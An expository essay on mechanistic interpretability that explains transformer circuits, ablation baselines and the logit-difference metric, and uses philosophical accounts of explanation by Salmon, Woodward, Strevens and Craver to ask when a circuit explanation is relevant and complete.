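# When Is a Circuit Explanation of a Neural Network Sufficient and Complete?

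## Neural networks, circuits and the removal of components

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so no programmer writes the steps that the trained network follows from input to output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the network's internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The result is usually a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. A circuit leaves out most of the network, and whether that omission is acceptable is a question about explanation as well as engineering.

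### The parts of a transformer

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors. A transformer language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, most readers would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested this model on 100,000 sentences of the same form.

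Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the computation in a simplified form. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. The vector at each token position then passes through the layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

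Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of the attention heads in that layer, and fₗ is the contribution of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

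Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current token and those before it, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result at the current position. In the example, only attention can carry information about "Mary", the second word, to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The heads in one layer work independently and in parallel. An MLP works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

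The running sum h is the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that every layer "reads" its input from and "writes" its output to by addition. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

This structure can be represented as a graph. A node is a component of the computation, an edge is a direct connection between two components, and a path is a chain of such connections. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) interpret the graph causally, with the input as the cause, the output as the effect, and every component between them as a possible mediator.

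The number of nodes in a network depends on what counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five fairly small recent models, which have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if a node is a single MLP neuron. Other researchers use features as nodes. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is an animal", that a network encodes somewhere in its activations (the values its components take on a given input).

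The number of paths grows much faster. GPT-2 small has 12 heads and one MLP block in each layer. In each layer, a path can pass through one of the heads or bypass them all (13 options), then pass through the MLP block or bypass it (2 options). Over 12 layers, that gives 26¹² paths from input to output, about 10¹⁷, even without distinguishing token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which often makes it impractical to test whole paths.

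A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges, together with the claim that this subset produces a given behaviour. The claim distinguishes a circuit from a subgraph of nodes picked at random. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which covers 1.1% of the model's (head, token position) pairs.

### What the circuit has to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. "The model outputs Mary" would be an unwieldy one, because that output depends on many facts: the text is in English, the next word should probably be a name, two names have occurred, and one of them has occurred twice. Researchers usually ask the narrower question of why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" on sentences of this kind. The explanandum is then a contrast between two outputs over a stated set of inputs, so the explanation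 can leave out whatever favours both names equally.

The standard measure of this contrast is the logit difference, which for the example is

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

For example, suppose that only three continuations are at all likely, and that two components, A and B, each feed the output directly. A adds 2 to the logit of each of the two names, and B adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" alone.

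| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "the" | Logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16 | 14 | 13 | 84% | 3 |
| Without A | 14 | 14 | 11 | 49% | 3 |
| Without B | 14 | 14 | 13 | 42% | 1 |

A and B look about equally important when measured by the probability of "Mary", but the logit difference distinguishes them because only B affects which name the model outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference for this reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They add that it suits the architecture because the residual stream is a sum, so each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other components contribute.

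GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on these sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although it gives the right name a mean probability of only 49%. The logit difference rises if the right name's logit rises or the wrong name's falls, so in a model that leans towards "John", an intervention that only damages the computation can look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

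### Ablation and its baselines

Researchers test whether a component matters to the contrast by removing it and measuring the effect. This removal, called ablation or knockout, means running the network as usual but overwriting the component's activation with a value that lacks the information of interest. That value is called the baseline, and three kinds are common.

Suppose another hypothetical head adds a single number to the residual stream. In sentences like the example, the number is 7 when the right answer is the first name and 3 when it is the second. The two cases are equally frequent, so the number averages 5 over many such sentences. In the example itself, the right answer, "Mary", comes first, so the head contributes 7.

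Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which removes both the 2 that depends on the sentence and the 5 that does not. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output the same way, into a mean and a deviation from it, and so treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's whole output. Later components developed during training with the 5 always present, so removing it may make them malfunction for reasons unrelated to Mary or John. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value and found the results of zero ablation noisy.

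Mean ablation puts in 5, the average over some reference set of inputs. It deletes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant, so it can reveal that a head only supplies a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small model whose squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002 when the outputs of its first-layer heads were replaced with their means. The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects how large a circuit looks. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model needs more components to maintain its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

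The choice of reference set determines what information the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so their baseline lacks both the identity of the names and the fact that one repeats. It keeps the grammar because they took each mean within a single sentence template. If they had averaged over sentences like the example, the mean would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every such sentence and helps with the task.

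Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. With the invented head, a sentence whose right answer is the second name supplies a 3, and the head now pushes towards the wrong name. A sentence whose right answer is the first name supplies a 7, and nothing changes. Resampling therefore removes only the information that differs between the two inputs and replaces it with the other input's. Heimersheim and Nanda choose the other sentence to control which information differs. With "Mary and John … Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and both the name and its position change. With "John and Mary … Mary", the right answer is again "John" but still comes first, so the comparison identifies components that carry the name, but not those that carry only its position. A third name, as in "Mary and John … Alice", shows which components respond to repetition.

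Researchers who choose such pairs often express the result as a share of the gap between the two runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the altered sentence, restore one component's activation from the original, and compute

(LD after restoring − LD altered) / (LD original − LD altered).

Suppose the original sentence gives a logit difference of 3 and the altered one gives −3. If restoring a single head in the altered run brings the difference to 0, that head scores 0.5.

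Mueller and colleagues point out that a carefully matched pair of inputs reveals components tied to the one thing that differs between them but misses others that the task also needs. They add that zero and mean ablation find more components but also disturb unrelated information.

No baseline, then, only deletes information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance. It can delete information about the input, as intended, or it can "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting information that is false or that conflicts with what other components carry. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component's activation. For the median component on the Mary and John task, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0%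 of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. The best constant does no worse than the other methods by construction, but the size of the gap is an empirical finding, which they interpret to mean that spoofing causes most of the damage in an ordinary ablation. A large drop in performance is therefore weaker evidence of a component's importance than it appears.

Ablations also differ in how much of the network they affect. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes only what one of those components receives, and ablating a path changes only what passes along a single chain from input to output. The narrower interventions have fewer side effects but generally take more computation.

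### What entitles a circuit to leave things out

A circuit that explains why a model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" omits nearly all of the network. Some of what it omits matters a lot to the output. Wang and colleagues include no MLPs in their circuit, yet the model cannot do the task when they knock out all the MLPs after the first layer. The question of what justifies such omissions has three parts, which need different kinds of answer.

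One part concerns relevance, or which factors belong in the explanation. A component can affect the output without belonging there. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to the word "dog". Removing it may make "is" less likely relative to "are" after a singular subject, but the neuron reveals little about how the model handles subject-verb agreement. Deciding relevance therefore requires some principle that specifies what is needed besides an effect on the measured quantity.

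Another part is how many of the relevant factors the explanation must include. Components' contributions range from large to small, and a circuit can nearly always recover a little more of the behaviour if it includes more of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%. This is a sensible way to weigh the trade-off, but it does not determine when an explanation is complete.

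To test either kind of claim, one can ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour fails, or ablate everything else and see whether it survives. The results of both tests depend on the choice of baseline, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. A failure after ablation can also be uninformative. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own.

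## What makes a factor relevant to an explanation

No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon used this example in 1971 against the deductive-nomological model of explanation, whose best-known defender was Carl Hempel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. The deduction shows that the event was to be expected. Defenders of the model could deny that the sentence about men and pills is a law, but they have no agreed definition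 of a law that excludes it. It is also easy to construct other examples, such as one about salt that a witch has hexed. All such salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that a particular hexed sample will dissolve, although the hex contributes nothing.

Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises spoil an explanation but not an argument, since adding true premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Similarly, when researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, adding idle components does not make it fail. If 26 attention heads reproduce the behaviour, so will those 26 plus a few idle ones, and so will the whole network. Passing this test therefore does not show that every component in the circuit is relevant.

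### Probabilities and causal processes

Salmon's first remedy was to define relevance by probability. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Birth control pills are irrelevant to whether a man becomes pregnant, because the probability is zero with or without them, but they are relevant for women because they change the probability. On this view, an explanation divides the population by every factor that changes the probability of the outcome, then states which group the case belongs to. Suppose penicillin speeds recovery from a streptococcal infection only if the strain is not resistant, and nothing else affects how fast patients recover. The explanation of a quick recovery then needs only two groups: treated patients with a non-resistant strain, and everyone else.

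Different causal arrangements can, however, produce the same probabilities. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings a storm. The reading and the storm are correlated, but someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the reading. Salmon concluded from this that the reading is irrelevant. But the same pattern of probabilities would hold if the reading changed the pressure and the pressure then brought the storm, in which case the reading would be a cause. Recorded activations of a network have the same limitation. A head's activation might perfectly predict the answer "Mary" because the head and the output both depend on some earlier head, even if the output does not depend on the first head at all.

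In 1984 Salmon proposed a causal account instead. A causal process, such as a baseball in flight, can carry a mark. If the ball is scuffed, the scuff stays on it as it travels. A shadow is not a causal process, because a change to its shape disappears unless something keeps renewing it. Salmon defined a causal interaction as a meeting of two causal processes in which each changes the other, as in a collision. On his account, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it or that make it up.

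This account excludes shadows, but it does not separate the relevant features of a process from the rest. Suppose a cue stick strikes a cue ball and leaves chalk on it, and the cue ball then strikes the eight ball and passes on some of the chalk. The cue ball carries both chalk and momentum and transfers some of both in the same collision. Tracing every process and interaction does not reveal that the eight ball's motion depends on the cue ball's mass and velocity, and not on the chalk. Hitchcock, in *Discussion: Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995), concluded that Salmon's web of processes and interactions is too sparse to supply a notion of relevance.

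The objection applies especially to transformers, because nearly every attention head and MLP has an unbroken connection to the output through the residual stream. Component A in the earlier example, which raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, reaches the output just as the chalk reaches the eight ball, but it makes no difference to which name the model ranks higher. A diagram of connections can therefore rule components out, but it cannot show that the remaining ones matter.

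### Relevance as what an intervention would change

Hitchcock's objection suggests asking what the outcome would have been if each factor had been different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, makes this the basis of explanation. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire, whose strength at distance r is

E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r),

where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation of this formula does more than show that the field was to be expected. It also shows how the field would change with more charge or at a greater distance, and the same method gives the field for a wire bent into a circle. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference, so the metal does not belong in the explanation. The pills fail for the same reason: if John Jones stopped taking them, he would still not become pregnant.

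Questions of this sort need care, because in one sense the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen. Woodward therefore restricts them to changes that an intervention produces. An intervention on X, for the purpose of testing its effect on Y, has to meet three conditions:

- The change in X is due entirely to the intervention.
- The intervention changes Y, if at all, only through X.
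- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y.

Turning the barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions but does not cause a storm. X is relevant to Y if some intervention on X would change Y while suitable other variables are held fixed. Ablation is close to an ideal intervention because overwriting a head's activation disconnects it from everything that normally determines its value and leaves the rest of the network's mechanisms unchanged.

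A clean intervention can still mislead, because most relationships hold only over a limited range. Woodward's example is an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation can explain differences in height as long as the changes are modest, even though it breaks down if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Some ablations are misleading because they fall outside the range that the explanation has to cover. The earlier hypothetical head only ever contributes 7 or 3, so setting it to 0 falls outside that range, even though it is a legitimate intervention with a real effect.

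The phrase "while suitable other variables stay fixed" conceals a larger problem, which arises when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, discuss a simple diagram of three neurons in which e fires if c or a fires:

e = c ∨ a

Suppose that both c and a fire. Whether c is relevant to e depends on the value at which the experimenter holds a.

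| Value of a | If c fires | If c does not fire | Does c make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing, as it actually was | e fires | e fires | No |
| Not firing | e fires | e does not fire | Yes |

If other variables must keep their actual values, neither c nor a is relevant, although e would not have fired if both had been silent. As Hitchcock (2007) notes, many philosophers think such cases refute the idea that an effect must depend on each of its causes. A common repair is to let the experimenter hold a at a value it did not actually have. If a is held silent, e depends on c, so c is a cause, and a is a cause by the same reasoning. Andreas and Guenther trace this repair through several accounts, including one in Woodward's 2003 book.

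That permission can make a factor count as relevant even though it did nothing on the run in question. This happens if a is instead a backup that fires only when c does not. On an ordinary run, c fires, a stays silent and e fires. But if the experimenter may hold c silent, a makes a difference to e and so is relevant. This is the right result if we want to explain why e fires so reliably, but the wrong one if we want to explain why e fired this time. The setting of a also determines what an ablation of c shows. If a is free to respond, it takes over and e still fires. If the experimenter freezes a at its original silent value, e stops. The same ablation can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether c matters, and its result means little unless the researcher states what the rest of the network was allowed to do.

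Woodward's 1997 paper avoids these cases by explaining only general patterns and averages, not single events. This does not help much with networks, because two components can duplicate each other on every input, and averaging over inputs then hides both.

### Removing whatever the outcome does not need

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens takes it for granted that any event has a vast number of physical causal influences, and asks which of them made a difference to whether it occurred. He starts with more than enough factors to guarantee the event and removes those that the guarantee does not need, rather than changing one factor and observing the outcome. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point.

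*Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) illustrates the procedure with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. The procedure starts with true statements about the throw, the position of the jar, the absence of obstacles, the relevant laws and anything else that had a physical influence, down to the slight gravitational pull of a bystander. Together the statements must entail that the jar breaks. The deduction must also follow the causal process from cause to effect, which rules out deducing the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow.

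The next step is to delete statements one at a time and check whether it still follows that the jar breaks. The statement about the bystander's pull can be deleted, because the pull slightly altered the paths of the shards but the jar would have broken anyway. The statement about the Earth's gravity has to stay. Deleting it leaves the strength of gravity open, which is different from asserting that there is no gravity. Gravity might then be so strong that the ball drops to the ground before it reaches the jar, so it no longer follows that the jar breaks.

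The statements left after deletion are still too detailed, so the last step is to weaken each one as far as possible without breaking the entailment. For example, the exact speed of the ball becomes a range of speeds. Without a limit, this step would produce a statement like "a cannonball or a sonic boom hit the jar", which entails the breaking but combines two quite different explanations. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the processes a statement covers must be close to one another in their underlying physics. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the result, which Strevens calls an explanatory kernel, as the best balance of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

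Critics of the account object most strongly to cohesion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports doubts about whether physics gives any objective measure of how close two processes are. Ecologists apply the same equations to many pairs of predator and prey, and they seem content with explanations that cover lions and zebras as well as spiders and flies. Researchers can inspect a neural network at its lowest level, where they can read every parameter and activation, but they would still have to choose how similar two internal computations must be to count as one.

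The result of the test also depends heavily on how finely one describes the event. If we were explaining the exact path of every shard, we could not leave out the bystander's pull or almost any other physical influence. Similarly, a researcher explaining a model's exact logit difference, to many decimal places, can leave out almost nothing. Circuits are small partly because researchers explain something coarser, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", which lets them leave out a great deal.

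Now suppose that two cannonballs strike the jar at the same instant, one thrown by the prince and one by the sultan's mother, and that either would have been enough to break it. We can delete the statement about the prince's throw, because the statement about the mother's throw still entails that the jar breaks. We could instead delete the statement about the mother's throw, but we can't delete both. There are therefore two successful reductions, and which one we reach depends on which statement we delete first.

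Strevens takes his answer to which throws are causes from John Mackie, who held that a cause is part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect but would not be sufficient without that part. A cause can be redundant in other, larger sets, so both throws are causes. The rule also handles the case in which the mother only stands ready to throw if the prince misses. The prince's throw is redundant in a set that includes her readiness, but it is still a cause because a set that omits her is not sufficient without it. Checking only whether the breaking would have happened without his throw gives the wrong answer here.

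Although the two simultaneous throws are equally causes, the kairetic account does not give a single explanation. Each throw has its own explanatory kernel, which the account counts as a complete explanation of the event even though it omits the other throw. Cohesion probably prevents merging the kernels into the more abstract statement that at least one ball hit the jar. In a related case, Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's arrives. The encyclopedia's entry on causal approaches points out that Strevens must treat these two throws as distant in the relevant sense, even if the rocks are alike and their paths nearly coincide, or else count Suzy's throw as a cause too. The entry argues that he needs a more principled basis for such judgements.

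A single successful reduction therefore identifies some relevant factors but cannot show that a factor it omits is irrelevant. Finding every relevant factor would require collecting all the successful reductions. A researcher who deletes heads from a network one by one until the behaviour is about to fail has carried out only one reduction, and deleting heads in a different order might have left different ones.

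### Relevant parts and background conditions

The examples so far concern events and their causes. Salmon called this the etiological side of explanation and distinguished it from the constitutive side, which concerns the parts and internal processes that make up the thing to be explained. A circuit explanation is constitutive, because the circuit's heads are part of the model's computation rather than something that precedes it. Carl Craver's account of constitutive relevance is an attempt to say which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour.

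Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the idea with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Some parts of the worm contribute to this response and others do not. There is no mechanism of the worm as such, only mechanisms for particular things that it does, so a part can be relevant to one behaviour and irrelevant to another. Craver's original criterion, mutual manipulability, came from the experiments that neuroscientists perform in such cases. If X is a part of the worm, it is enough for relevance that

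- some change to X's activity changes the worm's response, and
- some change to the worm's response changes X's activity.

A biologist might destroy a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML in a worm and find that the worm no longer backs up. She might then tap the head of an intact worm and record that ALML fires as the worm retreats. The neuron passes the test for relevance in both directions, from neuron to behavior and from behavior to neuron.

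Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second condition makes no sense on Woodward's definition of an intervention, which Craver had borrowed. On that definition, an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, and anything that changes the whole response must change some of its parts. One therefore cannot change the whole first and then observe the effect on its parts. The whole also cannot cause the change in its part, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.

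Craver and colleagues accept that wholes and parts do not cause each other and reinterpret the experiments instead. A biologist who taps the worm's head does not intervene on the whole response. She intervenes on its input, which comes earlier than the neuron's firing and is distinct from it. Behaviour, on this view, is a process that runs from an input to an output, and the question is whether the neuron's activity lies causally between them. Their revised criterion, which they call matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions:

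- Supplying the input while inhibiting X changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating X produces the output.
- When the input leads to the output, X's activity occurs as well.
- The activity of X is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range of values, in all these experiments.

The matching condition excludes evidence from unrelated effects. A touch on the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell, but no touch on the head makes it fire fast enough to die. The two findings therefore do not show that firing links a touch to the cell's death. The paper acknowledges that it has no general definition of an overlapping range or of activities of the same kind.

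Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision preserves the spirit of the original without its confusion. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts that it removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing constitutive relevance to causal mediation, which leaves nothing distinctive about parts and wholes. That would be a serious loss for a philosopher who wanted a special relation between a mechanism and its parts, but it matters less for circuits, because researchers already treat a network's components as mediators between its input and output.

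A more practical difficulty is that the original criterion, mutual manipulability, can leave the relevance of background conditions undecided. Someone whose heart stops can no longer recognise words on a screen, yet few people would include the heart in the mechanism of word recognition. Showing her a word does not noticeably change her heartbeat, so the heart does not meet the criterion, but the criterion is only a sufficient condition for relevance. Craver's test for irrelevance requires manipulation to fail in both directions, and for the heart it fails in only one. Craver and colleagues confirm that such cases are undecided.

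The revised criterion does little better. The heart fails the stimulation condition, because no way of making it beat causes someone to recognise a word. It passes the third condition as literally stated, because it beats throughout the task. It fails only if the input must also cause the activity, which is how Craver and colleagues intend the condition. Yet their own example of a bicycle shows that a part can fail these tests and still be relevant. The bottom bracket is the fixed part of the frame in which the spindle of the pedals turns. Pedalling does not change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by manipulating it, so it fails the same tests as the heart. Craver and colleagues nevertheless regard it as clearly part of the drive train. They conclude that their criterion cannot detect parts that contribute by staying unchanged, and that it can also miss redundant parts, such as one of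 two healthy kidneys.

The accounts of Woodward and Strevens do not automatically exclude the heart either. It counts as relevant for Woodward because stopping it changes the person's performance, and for Strevens because a derivation of her success would fail without the statement that her brain has an adequate blood supply. Strevens can at least move that statement into what he calls a framework, the set of conditions that an explanation presupposes without trying to explain. He can therefore record the distinction between a part and a background condition, but the investigator still has to draw it.

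We can better separate relevant factors from background conditions by stating the explanandum as a contrast. If we ask why someone read "table" and not "cable", their heart is irrelevant, because no ordinary change in their heartbeat would have made them read "cable" instead. If we ask why they could read at all, their heart is relevant. Similarly, a bicycle's bottom bracket is relevant to why the bicycle moves, but not to why it moves at one speed rather than another. On this approach, a part is a background condition only relative to a question, so researchers who disagree about whether a component belongs in a circuit may be asking different questions.

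### The experiment that each account calls for

Each of these accounts corresponds to something a researcher can do to a network.

| Account | Experiment on a network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon, statistical relevance | Record activations over many inputs and see which ones predict the output | Cannot distinguish a cause from a by-product |
| Salmon, causal processes | Trace the connections from a component to the output | Nearly every component has one |
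| Woodward | Change one component and hold others at stated values | The result depends on those values |
| Strevens | Keep a candidate circuit, let everything else vary, and shrink the circuit until the behaviour fails | Different orders of removal can leave different circuits |
| Craver and colleagues | Change the input and record the component, then inhibit and stimulate it within the same range | Misses constant and redundant components |

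The choice of ablation matters for the kairetic test. Strevens deletes a statement by leaving its truth open, so the nearest equivalent for a network is to give each discarded component many different values and check that the behaviour persists under all of them. Resample ablation over a wide range of inputs approximates this. Zero ablation instead sets each component to one particular value, which is like replacing a statement about gravity with the statement that there is no gravity, rather than deleting it.

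The matched experiments are easier to perform on a network than on a worm. A researcher can run the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, run an altered version in which the two names swap roles, and record whether a given head's activation changes. She can then insert the altered activation into the original run, which inhibits the head's normal contribution, and insert the original activation into the altered run, which stimulates it. Both values already satisfy the matching condition because they come from the network's own runs on sentences of the same kind, whereas an activation multiplied by ten would not satisfy it.

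A head that contributes 5 on every sentence would pass none of these tests, because its recorded activation never changes and swapping one 5 for another has no effect. Zero ablation might still disable the model, so the head resembles the bicycle's bottom bracket. Such a head is relevant to how the model manages the task at all, but not to why it prefers "Mary" to "John".

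## How much an explanation must include to be complete

A circuit can consist entirely of relevant components and still leave out half of the relevant ones. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience disagree about whether such omissions make an explanation worse. Most of their debate concerns the new mechanists, including Craver, who hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a mechanism as a causal system whose organised parts act together to produce some effect.

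### Are more details always better?

Critics say that this view turns every added detail into an improvement. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model explains a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it.
2. A model that describes more of the mechanism therefore explains the phenomenon better, and only a model that describes all of it is complete.
3. Many of the best explanations in science leave out most of the mechanism and would be no better for including it.
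4. So the new mechanists are wrong about what makes an explanation good.

In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw describe a case that supports step 3. Yu and colleagues (2017) divided the brains of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people into 90 regions and measured how closely the regions' activity was synchronized in each of five frequency bands. The hubs, which are the regions best connected in healthy people, had lost the most connectivity in the patients, and patients with less connected hubs did worse on cognitive tests. The proposed explanation for why only some patients have cognitive deficits is that their hubs are more damaged. The evidence so far is correlational, but if the explanation is right, listing every connection in every patient's brain would add nothing to it, because the lists would all differ and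 have only the hub damage in common.

Mechanists can accept steps 1 and 3 but reject step 2, which does not follow from step 1. Craver had already required "all and only" the relevant components and features in a 2007 book that Baumgartner and Casini quote, so irrelevant ones were never supposed to improve an explanation. Siegel and Craver add in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that a model needs to reveal only some details of the mechanism to be explanatory at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has also replied that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

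To reject step 2, a mechanist has to show that some details do not belong even in an ideal explanation. If convenience were the only reason to omit them, the fuller explanation would still be better.

### All and only the factors relevant to a contrast

Craver and David Kaplan tried to show this in 2020 by making completeness relative to a contrast. They call a mechanism Salmon-complete, after Wesley Salmon, for a contrast between P and P′ if it consists of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that contrast. Constitutive relevance, discussed above, is the relation between a mechanism and the parts that belong to it.

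In the earlier example with components A and B, what a complete explanation must include depends on which outputs are contrasted. A raised the logits of both names equally and B raised only that of "Mary", so a complete answer to why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" includes B and omits A. Suppose we ask instead why the same model prefers "Mary" to "the". The intact model gave "Mary" a logit of 16 and "the" a logit of 14. Removing either component lowered "Mary" to 14 and left "the" unchanged, which closed the gap, so a complete answer includes both components.

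Craver and Kaplan therefore replace "more details are better" with "more relevant details are better". Other things being equal, a model that includes more of the factors relevant to a contrast explains that contrast better. They grant that omitting a relevant factor can make a model easier to use, but they count ease of use as a different virtue from explanatory power. On their view, a circuit explanation that drops a weakly relevant head for readability loses some explanatory power.

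Whether a statement explains anything can also depend on the question being asked. In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, so it helps to explain why the balloon popped. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Siegel and Craver use the term "phenomenal model" for a model that gives a system's inputs and outputs without its relevant internal structure. "GPT-2 small outputs the name that has occurred only once" is a phenomenal model. It helps to explain why a chatbot built on GPT-2 gave a particular answer, but not how the network finds the name.

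Salmon-completeness defines what a complete explanation would contain, but not how to find those contents. Craver's experiments for constitutive relevance can miss parts that never change and parts that have a duplicate, so the set of all parts that pass them may not be Salmon-complete.

### Whether contrasts exist in the world

In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel agreed with Craver that completeness depends on a contrast, but argued on three grounds that contrasts do not fit his ontic conception of explanation. On this conception, the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon, and a scientist's description only reports the explanation.

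One difficulty is known as the odd ontology problem. A neuron's voltage peaking at 30 mV is an event. "30 mV and not 40 mV" is not a second event, because the voltage never peaked at 40 mV. If such contrasts are among the things we explain, and the things we explain have to exist in the world, then the world must contain strange items made up partly of what did not occur.

Mechanists usually distinguish mechanisms by the phenomena they produce. If each contrast is a separate phenomenon, a neuron that fires once has one mechanism for peaking at 30 mV rather than 31, another for peaking at 30 mV rather than 50, and so on without end.

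The problem of ontic completeness is that a mechanism cannot lack any of its own parts, so if the mechanism itself is the explanation, every explanation is complete. Criticising an explanation for leaving something out makes sense only if the explanation is a description of the mechanism.

Kohár and Krickel's repair is to treat a contrast, and the answer to it, as descriptions. There is then one neuron with one mechanism, about which we can ask many questions. Krickel and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron whose action potential, the voltage spike with which it fires, always peaks at 30 mV and never higher:

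1. Find all the parts, activities and organisation that make up this neuron's action potential.
2. Find the mechanisms that make up action potentials with a peak above 30 mV.
3. Choose the one among them that is most similar to this neuron's mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two mechanisms that all the mechanisms from step 2 share.

The list in step 4 is the explanation. It includes only differences that all the higher-peaking mechanisms share. Otherwise, it would include details peculiar to one of them, such as whatever produces a peak of exactly 35 mV. The shared differences can be abstract. For example, we might ask why a signal passes from one population of neurons to another when it might have failed to. The explanation would leave out the number of neurons and the length of their axons, and one hypothesis is that the signal passes because the two populations are active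 in step. An explanation this abstract can be complete, so the method also works for the Alzheimer's case.

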